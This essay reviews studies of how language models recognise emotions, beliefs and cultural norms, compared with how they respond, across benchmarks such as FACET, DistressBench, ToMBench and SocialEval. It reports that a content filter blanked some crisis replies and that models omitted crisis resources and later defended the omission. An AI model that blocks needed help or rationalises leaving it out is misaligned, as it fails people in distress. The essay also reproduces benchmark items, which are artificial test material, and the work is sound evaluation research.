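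Social adequacy, where the model picks what to say or do, differs from the average over the keyed tasks. Accuracy on it correlates with the dialogue ratings at +0.67 in Chinese and +0.54 in English, while the other four tasks correlate negatively in both languages, from −0.10 to −0.67. With five tasks and only nine models, one high figure could be luck, and the two languages are not independent checks because the models are the same. But the pattern makes sense, since picking a good reply is closer to writing one than picking an emotion label is. If it holds up with more models, the poor agreement in FACET has more to do with what most of the items test than with their multiple-choice format.

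### What the dialogue judge rewarded

GPT-5's low ratings depend on the judgement of another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each pair of replies in both orders without seeing the models' names. To choose a judge, the researchers had three psychological experts and seven candidate judges label the same 75 questions. Gemini's overall agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.64, slightly below GPT-5's 0.67, but the researchers chose Gemini because its agreement was steadier across the five qualities. On naturalness it reached 0.57, while no other candidate scored above 0.43.

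Gemini was also one of the nine models ranked. Hiding the names does not stop a model from rating its own style more highly, but Gemini came third in Chinese and seventh in English, so there is little sign that it heavily favoured itself.

The instructions to the judge are a bigger reason for caution. For all five qualities, they reduced an English reply's advantage by one step if it was longer than 300 words, and required a reply of more than 480 words to be much better to win. For naturalness, the judge also marked down replies with more than three suggestions, long sentences, or a structure such as "first, second". GPT-5 came last on naturalness in both languages. It came fifth of nine in English on helping the user explore a feeling.

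In one example, a woman cooks an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. Doubao's reply addressed the contrast between the two occasions. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered a list of options for raising the matter with him.

Many people would prefer Doubao's reply, and tone is part of responding well, so the judge had some reason to reward it. But telling GPT-5 to answer in a few plain sentences might raise its ranking by several places, and FACET includes no such comparison. FACET's dialogue ratings may therefore reflect a model's default style more than the limit of its ability.

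*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a different kind of test, supports the suspicion that style explains part of the result. It had 20 models talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns. GPT-4o played each of 100 users and recorded the user's private thoughts, and Qwen3 235B graded the conversation from that user's point of view. GPT-5 ranked second for resolving the user's problem and tenth for sounding human. But it ranked only seventh for improving the user's mood, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

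EmoHarbor's judge is also a problem, because Qwen3 235B gave itself the highest average score but finished sixth in FACET's Chinese dialogue and last in its English dialogue. When it could see the user's profile and simulated thoughts, its grades correlated at 0.41 to 0.61 with those of people who had rated their own conversations with chatbots. For the seven models in both studies, the ranking in EmoHarbor correlates at 0.43 with the ranking in FACET's Chinese dialogue, so the two tests of emotional support agree only moderately. Ranking the models by accuracy against FACET's Chinese answer key gives a lower correlation with EmoHarbor, at 0.11.

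### Whether FACET's keyed answers are right

As with the STEU, a model could lose points by disagreeing with a questionable key. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* uses 62 labels, including anger, annoyance, irritability, dissatisfaction, aversion, disgust and frustration, and gives no credit for a similar label. In one hidden-emotion item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the junior's emotion as grievance, while the key gives aversion or dissatisfaction. The researchers say the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt, but a person in that position could well feel both.

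The sample item for social adequacy is harder to defend. In this item, you are the best man at a wedding and saw the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party, but you don't know what the couple have agreed about such behaviour. The bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything. The answer scored as correct is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom is scored as wrong, although it also avoids making an accusation that might be mistaken.

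Psychologists and psychotherapists reviewed the items over several rounds, so the answer key is more than one person's opinion. But the paper gives no human scores on the same items, so it is hard to say how many of the missing points are the models' errors. The English figures are especially doubtful. On hidden emotions, GPT-5 scored 57.6% in Chinese but only 31.9% in English, and no model scored above 38.3% in English. The researchers chose the labels partly for their relevance to Chinese emotional expression, so the answer key may fit English usage less well, even though they checked the translations by translating them back.

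An unreliable answer key pulls correlations towards zero, so it could hide a modest positive relation between recognition and response, but it is unlikely to make a strong positive one negative.

### Real conversations with the participants' own labels

For *AttuneBench*, also from May 2026, eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money, family or breakups. They tagged changes in their own mood using a standard list of 20 emotions. For each of the chatbot's replies, they saw a second version that it had written after learning what they wanted, wrote a third version themselves, and then compared the three.

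Eleven newer models went through the transcripts. At each turn, every model drafted its own reply and guessed which mood tags the participant had chosen and how the participant had ranked the three versions.

How well a model recognised emotions had little relation to how well it predicted the preferred reply or drafted its own. Across all 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, the emotion score that gives partial credit for near misses had a correlation of −0.04 with predicting the preferred reply and +0.12 with the quality of the draft. When the eleven models are ranked in the same way as FACET's nine, the correlations are −0.32 and −0.28, respectively.

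One reason for the near-zero correlations is that every model was poor at guessing the tags. The stricter emotion score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's tags that were right with the share of the participant's tags that it found. A perfect score is 1. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141. Differences that small are mostly noise, so they can't be expected to correlate with another measure. The three human judges in the pilot scored only 0.17 to 0.19, so much of what participants felt was probably not in the text. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that recognition and response are separate abilities, and better evidence that guessing mood tags is a poor way to choose between current models.

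The models differed much more in how well they predicted preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the preferred reply from a pair 64.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B did so 45.0% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Five models' rankings of the three versions were, on average, negatively correlated with the participants' rankings. When conversations left people in a worse mood, their emotions were the hardest to guess but their preferences were the easiest, perhaps because people who feel bad have clearer views about what they want to hear.

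Even so, predicting which reply someone prefers means judging replies that others have written. Claude Opus 4.7, which did this best, came last at identifying which features a participant wanted in a reply, such as a follow-up question or advice. The only responses the models wrote themselves were the drafts, which the participants never saw. Their only grader was Mistral Large, itself one of the eleven models. The pool of participants is also small, and one contributed 50 of the 200 conversations while another contributed only two.

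### From noticing a crisis to acting on it

People agree more about what a reply should contain in a suicidal crisis than after a forgotten anniversary. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, usually one message or three. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist from the clinician's notes, and the clinician revised it. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria. The final checklists have about ten criteria each, weighted by importance. Three language models decide by majority vote whether the last reply meets each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, agreement was 0.73 between the models' verdicts and individual clinicians, and 0.64 among the clinicians themselves.

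The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model satisfied 71.4%. The gaps were largest where the model had to do something in its reply.

| What the criteria ask of the reply | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| No shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
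| Correct crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Practical steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| A statement that the model is no clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row is weak evidence about care, because the drafting prompt put that criterion into every checklist and the clinicians gave it little weight. The contrast between compassion and practical steps is more informative. Several models passed more than 85% of the compassion criteria but fewer than half of those for calming the situation, so a reply can be warm without improving the person's situation.

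Rein and colleagues then examined the 36,337 conversations, across all models and three runs, in which a model had met every recognition criterion. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model missed at least one resource action that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The best model missed at least one such action in 15.9% of the conversations where it had met every recognition criterion.

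Most of these replies offered some help but left something out. The criterion is strict, since a reply that gets two resources right and omits a third counts as a miss. In a random sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, and 77.0% named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route, often because the model had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it.

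The 35.3% figure also doesn't show whether recognition helps, because Rein and colleagues do not report how often models missed a resource action when they had not recognised the crisis. Their results for the best and weakest models suggest that models that recognise the crisis more often also miss resource actions less often. The best model fully recognised the crisis in 1,786 of 2,139 conversations. The weakest did so in only 322, and it missed a resource action in 69.6% of those conversations. As with EQ-Bench, this is probably because the models differ widely in general ability. Recognition can therefore distinguish a very weak model from a strong one but still be of little use for comparing two strong ones.

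The clinicians also agreed least on recognition, giving the same verdict on 75.1% of the criteria. Rein and colleagues trace this to an unclear standard. Some clinicians may have wanted the reply to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it. A model that immediately gives a suicidal user the right phone number could therefore fail on recognition if it doesn't name the danger.

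Some failures were unrelated to understanding. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of the conversations, apparently because a filter had blocked its response. The filter acted on 34.2% of the conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to the developer or to the service they used to access the model.

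Longer replies to the same conversation tended to meet more criteria, with a correlation of 0.43, whereas FACET penalises length. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. A reply of 747 words would have received FACET's strictest length penalty. There are reasons for both approaches, since a safety plan takes space and a hurt spouse may not want a page of advice. But writing long replies can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on the other, and no single recognition score could predict both.

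Rein and colleagues also looked into why models leave things out. They paired replies that had failed a criterion with replies that met it, and tested 22 of the models on pairs drawn from their own failures. In one version, the model saw no criteria and was asked which message was better to send. In another, it saw the criterion and was asked which reply met it. For 85.0% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but did not consider that reply better when shown no criteria. For only 4.1%, the model could not tell the replies apart even when it saw the criterion.

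This points to disposition more than competence, though the experiment tested choices between finished replies and cannot show what happened when the model wrote the original. Some of the gap does seem to come from a lack of skill, because even after models were given their own account of what had been missing, they met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. They also favoured a better reply more when another model had written it than when it was the clinicians' reference reply, so they may have been rejecting the wording in part.

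In 39.4% of cases concerning crisis resources, the models explicitly argued that leaving them out had been right. They may be rationalising, or they may be right that some users would find another hotline number dismissive. Rein and colleagues leave that question to clinicians, and found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply is adequate.

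## Predicting what people think and dealing with them

Rein and colleagues found in crisis conversations that a model can recognise a person's distress and still leave out help the person needs. Similarly, a model might be able to identify what someone thinks, or predict what they will do next, but not use this when dealing with them. Most tests of theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's mental states, consist only of questions about a written story.

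### The false-belief task

The best-known test comes from child psychology, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of it. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece, puts the rest in the green cupboard and leaves. Where will Maxi look for the chocolate when he comes home?

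The answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. A child who says "green" knows where the chocolate is but has not considered what Maxi believes. In the original 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

In 2023, Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of this kind. For a later version of the study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, to keep the models from relying on memory. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

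In one type of story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The test asks whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The correct answer is jam, and GPT-4 solved 90% of such items. Ullman then made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the correct answer is ice cream, but GPT-3.5 gave "jam" a probability of 95%. Shapira and colleagues tested a larger set of transparent-container stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% right. Guessing between two options would have scored 50%, so the models must have favoured the answer to the familiar story.

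In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the cause by adding one small clarification at a time to 14 stories. They ran each version 20 times.

| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and Anna reads the label | 20% |
| The same, and anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
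| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had not inferred that a person who looks at a see-through container will recognise its contents. On this account, the model lacked this piece of common sense but could reason about Anna's belief once it was supplied. Keller and Eisenmann find this plausible, since a model that learns only from text has no visual experience of transparent bags.

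But the sentence that helped most nearly states what Anna knows, which leaves the model less to infer. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models apply false-belief reasoning to any story that looks like a classic false-belief task. The added sentence may have made the story look less like one. Either way, GPT-4 failed, unprompted, to apply something that most adults would apply without thinking.

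### Theory of mind as multiple choice

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,860 multiple-choice items, newly written so that models could not have seen them in training. The items cover eight tasks from psychology, including false beliefs, hints and social blunders. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, and the model must choose why Mike might feel guilty rather than proud.

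- His brother forced him to learn the piano.
- He made a serious mistake and fears that others will discover it.
- The prize money will not pay for a new piano.
- His brother has no free time because he works to pay for Mike's lessons.

The last option fits the brother's praise best, though a hidden mistake could also make someone feel guilty. As in the emotion tests, the model does not have to think of either reason itself. Chen and colleagues chose this format because grading free answers by hand is expensive and graders disagree.

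The best of ten models, a version of GPT-4, scored 75.3%, while 20 graduate students scored 85.4%. But GPT-4 did better than the students on the false-belief items. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many published examples of the task and to its fixed plot, in which one person moves an object while another is away. New wording therefore prevents models from relying on memorised answers, but they can still rely on a memorised plot.

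Those models date from 2023, and more reasoning has not reliably helped newer ones. In a 2026 comparison described by Van Duijn and colleagues, Gong and colleagues found that accuracy on ToMBench and two similar tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer.

### Predicting a move and replying to it

People who can predict what someone will do normally adjust their own behaviour to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), who call theory of mind benchmarks "broken", argue that testers cannot assume language models do the same. They call the ability to predict another's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to it functional theory of mind.

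They measure adaptation by regret, which is the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible against a particular partner. Over T rounds,

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where rₜ is the model's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best strategy against that partner.

The simplest game is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. One example is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, playing against a partner that always chooses rock.

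1. Mixtral reads the rules and the results so far, and predicts the partner's next move. It was right 96.7% of the time.
2. The best reply to rock is paper. If Mixtral had always played the best reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.050 per round. This comes from the 3.3% of wrong predictions, which cost 1 point if they led to a tie and 2 if they led to a loss.
3. Mixtral's actual regret was 0.542, so it earned about 0.46 points per round when its own predictions could have earned it 0.95.

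Other models did worse. Llama 2 70B had a regret close to 1, which is the regret of a player who picks among the three moves at random.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

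The program in the last row keeps a table of what has followed each pair of moves.

The high prediction scores are due in large part to how Riemer and colleagues obtained them. They gave the model a log of the game that ended with words such as "the other player chose", and the model completed it. After forty lines that end in "rock", a model can continue the pattern without any idea of what the other player is thinking. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the prediction as a question, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. When they also had it reason step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing among three moves. The size of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind therefore depends on how the tester asks for the prediction.

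### Weak planning as an explanation

A model can also lose a game because it plans badly, even if it understands the other player perfectly. Riemer and colleagues' own results support this. In one condition, they told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, so it had nothing to infer. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was still 0.238. When they stressed that it should maximise its reward, its regret fell to 0.153. The simple program did better, with a regret of 0.083, although it started without knowing the payoffs or the partner's moves.

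The prompt caused some of the trouble. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. Llama 3, again knowing the partner's move, had a regret of 0.767 in this game. When the researchers removed the payoff table from the prompt, its regret fell to 0.241. Riemer and colleagues suspect the model has difficulty reasoning over a long record of rounds.

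The games are also odd tests of social skill. Mixing the three moves evenly is the textbook strategy for rock, paper, scissors because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes little sense against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that returns a partner's constant cooperation earns 8 points a round when it could earn 10 by betrayal. The 2-point difference counts as regret, though it would reflect the model's disposition rather than its competence. Riemer and colleagues included a cooperative game partly to check whether altruism explained the poor results, and the models had trouble with that game too.

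Success in these games is just as hard to interpret. The simple program beat every model in the table above by keeping track of moves, and nobody would say it understands people. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by behaviour and do not require the player to model its partner's mind. Their practical point, that accurate predictions did not indicate good play, holds whatever caused the failures.

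In some cases, a model may be able to predict what a partner will do but not use that prediction until it is prompted to make it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between the options, yet it kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when the prompt made it predict the partner's move before choosing. In Riemer and colleagues' games, the same technique left a large gap between predicting a partner's moves and acting on those predictions.

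### Newer models in games

The models in Riemer and colleagues' main experiments are now old, and a small reasoning model they also tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, already behaved differently. In rock, paper, scissors, its regret was only 0.074 against a partner that always played the same move, although it predicted just 63.7% of that partner's moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, which reacts to the model's own moves. It also did badly against a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but very well in the cooperative game.

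Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, on a form of hide-and-seek with two possible moves. The seeker wins if the players' moves match, and the hider wins if they differ. The model's opponents are programs. Some of them keep an estimate of the model's next move, which serves as their "belief", and the researchers know exactly what it is.

In a set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 66.7% of the time, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers told it the opponent's actual beliefs. It could therefore use the opponent's beliefs, but had trouble inferring them from the opponent's play. In a separate test, its estimates of the opponents' beliefs had a mean squared error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 it would have had by always guessing 50%. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own raised its score by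 about 9 points per 50-round match when it was the hider, but had no clear effect when it was the seeker.

Mixtral predicted well but played badly, and GPT-5.4's difficulty is almost the reverse. This is some evidence that newer models are better at acting on their predictions about another player, but it doesn't prove that the earlier gap has closed. A partner that only plays rock is much easier to predict than one that adapts, and the 54 decisions come from only six matches.

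### Separate abilities and reaching a goal

Games with two or three moves leave out most of what people do when they deal with each other. *SocialEval* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses stories with dialogue instead. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in Chinese, which the researchers translated into English. The model plays a character with a goal, and at each branch it picks the character's next line from about two options. On average, a story has between nine and ten routes, and only one or two reach the goal.

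In one story, bullies corner a boy named Ming Qin in a school toilet and demand money. If he hands it over and begs them to let him go, he gets away for the moment. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway.

The researchers also made 2,493 multiple-choice items that each test a specific ability. One tests persuasive skill by asking what Ming Qin should say to escape safely. Some of the wrong options promise money but spoil the offer by adding a threat.

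The best models nearly matched people on the separate abilities but were further behind at reaching goals. In Chinese, 20 graduate students averaged 80.2% on the ability items and reached the goal in 61.8% of stories. DeepSeek-R1, the best model on both measures, scored 77.6% and 47.1%. In English, the best models scored 3.6 points lower than people on abilities and 9.5 points lower on goals.

The abilities still predicted which models would reach their goals. Across all 19 models, the two Chinese rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.95. As with EQ-Bench, much of this could come from differences in general ability. But the correlation is 0.86 among the eight models that reached the most goals, far from the negative correlations in FACET. One likely reason for the difference is that both parts of SocialEval have the model choose between lines the same team wrote, whereas FACET compared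 choosing a label with writing a reply.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether the choices reflect what models would say without options to choose from. They had five models write the character's next line and asked annotators whether it resembled one of the options. In Chinese, 67% of the lines did, and in 81% of those cases the model had also picked that option in the test. The models therefore wrote something like their chosen option only about 54% of the time (67% × 81%). The researchers take these results as support for multiple choice, but the limited match makes SocialEval better evidence of how well models choose over several steps than of how well they hold a conversation.

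Models may miss some goals because of their disposition rather than a lack of ability. In stories about competition, manipulation or conflict, they trailed people by more than 20 points in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues examined branches where people went on to succeed and models failed. GPT-4o picked a friendly or otherwise positive line at 59% of them, compared with 38% for people. A model that won't manipulate someone loses points in these stories even if it is able to. But DeepSeek-R1 picked positive lines at only 39% of the branches, about as often as people did, so a preference for positive lines doesn't explain its failures.

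On a newer test without interaction, models scored higher than people. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides social intelligence into 11 areas and tests them with 137 items in Chinese. Each item describes a situation and gives three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole ranking matches the experts', so a random guess succeeds one time in six. Five models from 2026 averaged 75.1%, and 14 people averaged 70.4%. Like Schlegel and colleagues, the researchers counted repeated runs of a model as separate test-takers, so the models' lead is less certain than it looks.

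Communication was the models' weakest area, at 42.8%, compared with 51.8% for people. In one item about a first meeting, 71% of people ranked a 180-degree bow as the worst option. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never ranked it worst, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness.

The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored lowest on communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on it and lowest overall. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that communication is a fairly independent skill. That is possible, but the area has only 12 items, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differ by fewer than two of them. Even in the items on keeping up a long conversation, the model only ranks finished responses, so NICE does not test whether it could hold such a conversation well.

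## Tests of cultural knowledge with and without answer options

Standards of politeness at a first meeting vary from place to place, so researchers have built benchmarks to test what models know about particular cultures. Most are multiple choice. Several recent ones also include versions of the same questions without answer options, and models score much lower on those versions.

### Igbo proverbs and customs

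For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the Igbo of southern Nigeria, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or dropped those the speakers disagreed on.

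Each multiple-choice item has three wrong options, and each of these represents a particular misunderstanding. The most common type, the "Western default", interprets an Igbo custom through ideas such as individualism. Others substitute a Yoruba or Hausa custom, apply a stereotype about Africa as a whole, or describe only the surface of the practice. In outline, the item on the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke* looks like this:

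| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the proverb teach? | What does the proverb teach? |
| Options | Share first by extended family, then by nuclear family (correct). Divide everything into equal individual portions, whatever the family hierarchy (Western default). Two more wrong options. | None |
| Instruction | Type only the letter | Explain in two to four sentences |
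| Scoring | Right or wrong | 0, 1 or 2 on each of four qualities |

The researchers asked the questions entirely in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and AfriqueQwen 14B, which was built for African languages. The open-ended version used 59 of the questions. An Igbo linguist scored 1,415 answers for accuracy, depth, language and fit to the situation, without knowing which model had written them. An answer earned 2 points for accuracy if it was completely accurate and culturally specific, 1 if it was partly accurate or superficial, and 0 if it was wrong, invented or blank.

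On these 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its written answers were fully accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%, and no other model exceeded 4.5% on written answers. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 89.9% on multiple choice over the full benchmark and 3.4% on the open-ended sample.

The models' weak Igbo does not explain the gap between their multiple-choice scores and their explanations. It did lower some models' multiple-choice scores, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% entirely in Igbo. But the explanations were already poor in English, and for six of the eight models the accuracy of the explanations did not change significantly when the question was in Igbo. Gemini's average accuracy mark rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 entirely in Igbo. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice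 rewards pattern matching and that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language.

### Whether the two scores are comparable

The gap doesn't seem to be explained by a full explanation being a higher standard than a correct letter, because many answers would then have earned 1 point for being partly right, and almost none did. GPT-4o mini's average accuracy mark of 0.062 over 177 answers comes to 11 points. Four fully accurate answers earned 2 points each, so three answers earned 1 point and the other 170 earned nothing.

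Either nearly everything the model wrote was wrong, or the linguist rarely used the middle mark. There are some signs of strict marking. Under the guidelines, the linguist had to choose the lower mark when in doubt. "Shallow description" was the second most common error label for answers in English, although a superficial answer earns 1 point under the scoring rules. Each answer also received the same mark for depth as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot have real depth, but this doesn't explain why no accurate answer was shallow. They acknowledge that relying on one rater weakens their conclusions. A language model that judged the same answers gave much higher marks, though it may have been too lenient.

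Some questions may also not work without their options. One of the paper's three sample questions asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death, which makes little sense without a list of criteria.

The multiple-choice scores may also be too high. Seven of the eight models scored above 96% in English, including two small ones with 8 billion parameters. In the proverb item, the Western default calls for "absolute egalitarianism", and a model could reject such an extreme statement without knowing the proverb. Giving models only the options, as in the study of legal exam items, would show how well they can answer from the wording alone.

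Other differences matter less. GPT-OSS 120B's two scores come from different sets of questions, but GPT-4o mini's come from the same set and are just as far apart. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4o mini's 87.0% only to about 83%. GPT-OSS 120B was also retested, with more room to reason, on multiple-choice questions it had left blank, but not on open-ended ones. Its language scores are high enough that at most five of its 177 open-ended answers can have been blank, so the retests explain very little of the gap.

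None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026. Gemini's lead over the others suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, and newer models may do much better.

A fair comparison would use the same questions, languages, model settings and standard for a correct answer in both versions. For the proverb, a written answer would count as correct if it said that the extended family comes before the nuclear family, even if it said nothing else of value. At least two people would mark each answer. Igbo speakers would also take both versions, since people can often recognise a right answer that they could not have explained.

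### Removing only some of the help

Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, keep the content of the two formats much closer. They wrote 1,326 questions in Malay about Malaysian culture for each format. One question gives four statements about food:

- I. Nasi lemak usually comes with sambal and egg.
- II. Satay comes from Thailand.
- III. People often prepare rendang for festivals.
- IV. Traditional kuih are popular only in Sabah.

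In the conventional version, the model picks one of four combinations: "I, III", "I, II, III", "II, IV" or "I, III, IV". In the other version, it has to list every correct statement without being given these combinations. In other questions, the model has to put events in order or match items from two lists. The researchers call this format open-ended, but the model still sees the statements and only has to recognise which are true.

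All 14 models scored lower without the combinations. The drop ranged from 17.3 percentage points for a small Qwen3 model to 42.7 for MaLLaM Tiny, a model developed for Malaysia. GPT-4o fell by 29.5 points, from 67.9% to 38.4%. The paper describes the drop as at least 17%, meaning percentage points; every model lost at least 40% of its original score.

Much of this drop could occur even if the combinations hid no gaps in the models' knowledge. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 79% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right on 0.79⁴, or 39%, of such questions. If it can instead pick whichever of the four combinations is closest to its own judgments, it scores 61% on the food question, 22 points more with the same knowledge, because a single mistake about nasi lemak or rendang no longer makes its answer wrong.

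The required answer format also affects the scores. When Hew and colleagues made the models answer the second version in a fixed computer-readable format, MaLLaM Small's score rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, recovering nearly half of what it had lost. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 37.2% to 2.9% because the model did not follow the format.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *CultureForest* (2026) describes everyday situations in 53 countries and regions and offers four ways to behave, only one of which respects all the relevant norms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked that option 96.3% of the time. When it had to judge separately whether each option was appropriate, it got all four right in only 50.6% of cases. The second score is lower partly because it requires four correct judgments. A model that judged each option correctly 84% of the time would score about the same if its errors were independent.

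A benchmark that asks for a short factual answer provides better evidence of missing knowledge. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) asks about photographs from 13 African countries, for example what a traditional dish is called. MBZUAI, the researchers' institute, reports in *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026) that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78% of the English questions correctly with four options and 38% without them. Naming a dish requires little explanation, so the standard for a correct answer is nearly the same in both formats. Guessing accounts for only about 7 points of the 40-point gap. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect the difference between recognising a name and recalling it, which matters to a user who has no list of options to offer.

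### Knowing a custom and using it

A model can also recall a custom when asked about it but ignore it when giving advice. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested models on more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. They asked about taboos directly, for example whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which in China implies that his wife is unfaithful. They also wrote ordinary-looking requests in which a careless answer would break a taboo. In English, GPT-4o mini answered 76% of the direct questions correctly, but a language model used as a judge rated 71% of its replies to the ordinary-looking requests as offensive or harmful.

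The direct questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 76% corresponds to knowing roughly 52% of the taboos and guessing on the rest. If both kinds of question cover the taboos evenly, the model must have broken some taboos it knew, because 52% and 71% add up to more than 100%. These averages don't show how often it did so.

Units of measurement are a cleaner test because each country has a standard. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) used conversations with hints about where the user lives, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac. The model then had to give, for example, the temperature shown in a picture. With two hints, the best model of each family could almost always name the user's country when asked, but often answered in the wrong unit. The gap closed when the prompt told these models to work out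 the user's background before answering, although smaller models still had trouble.

A prompt like this can't help a model that lacks the knowledge. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much the societies differ. A model that gives bad advice on a custom may therefore not know the custom, or may know it and fail to apply it. To tell which, a tester has to measure both knowledge and application on the same custom.

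### Health advice that fits the user

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up on indirect signals of a user's customs, since people rarely list their customs before asking about their health. Its health benchmark, CCBench-Health, has 60 fictional users, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The researchers took health norms from profiles compiled by experts on these cultures and linked each norm to one or more values, such as family duty or modesty. They then randomly chose which values each user held. A user follows a norm if they hold most of its values, avoids it if they reject most of them, and is neutral if they hold as many as they reject.

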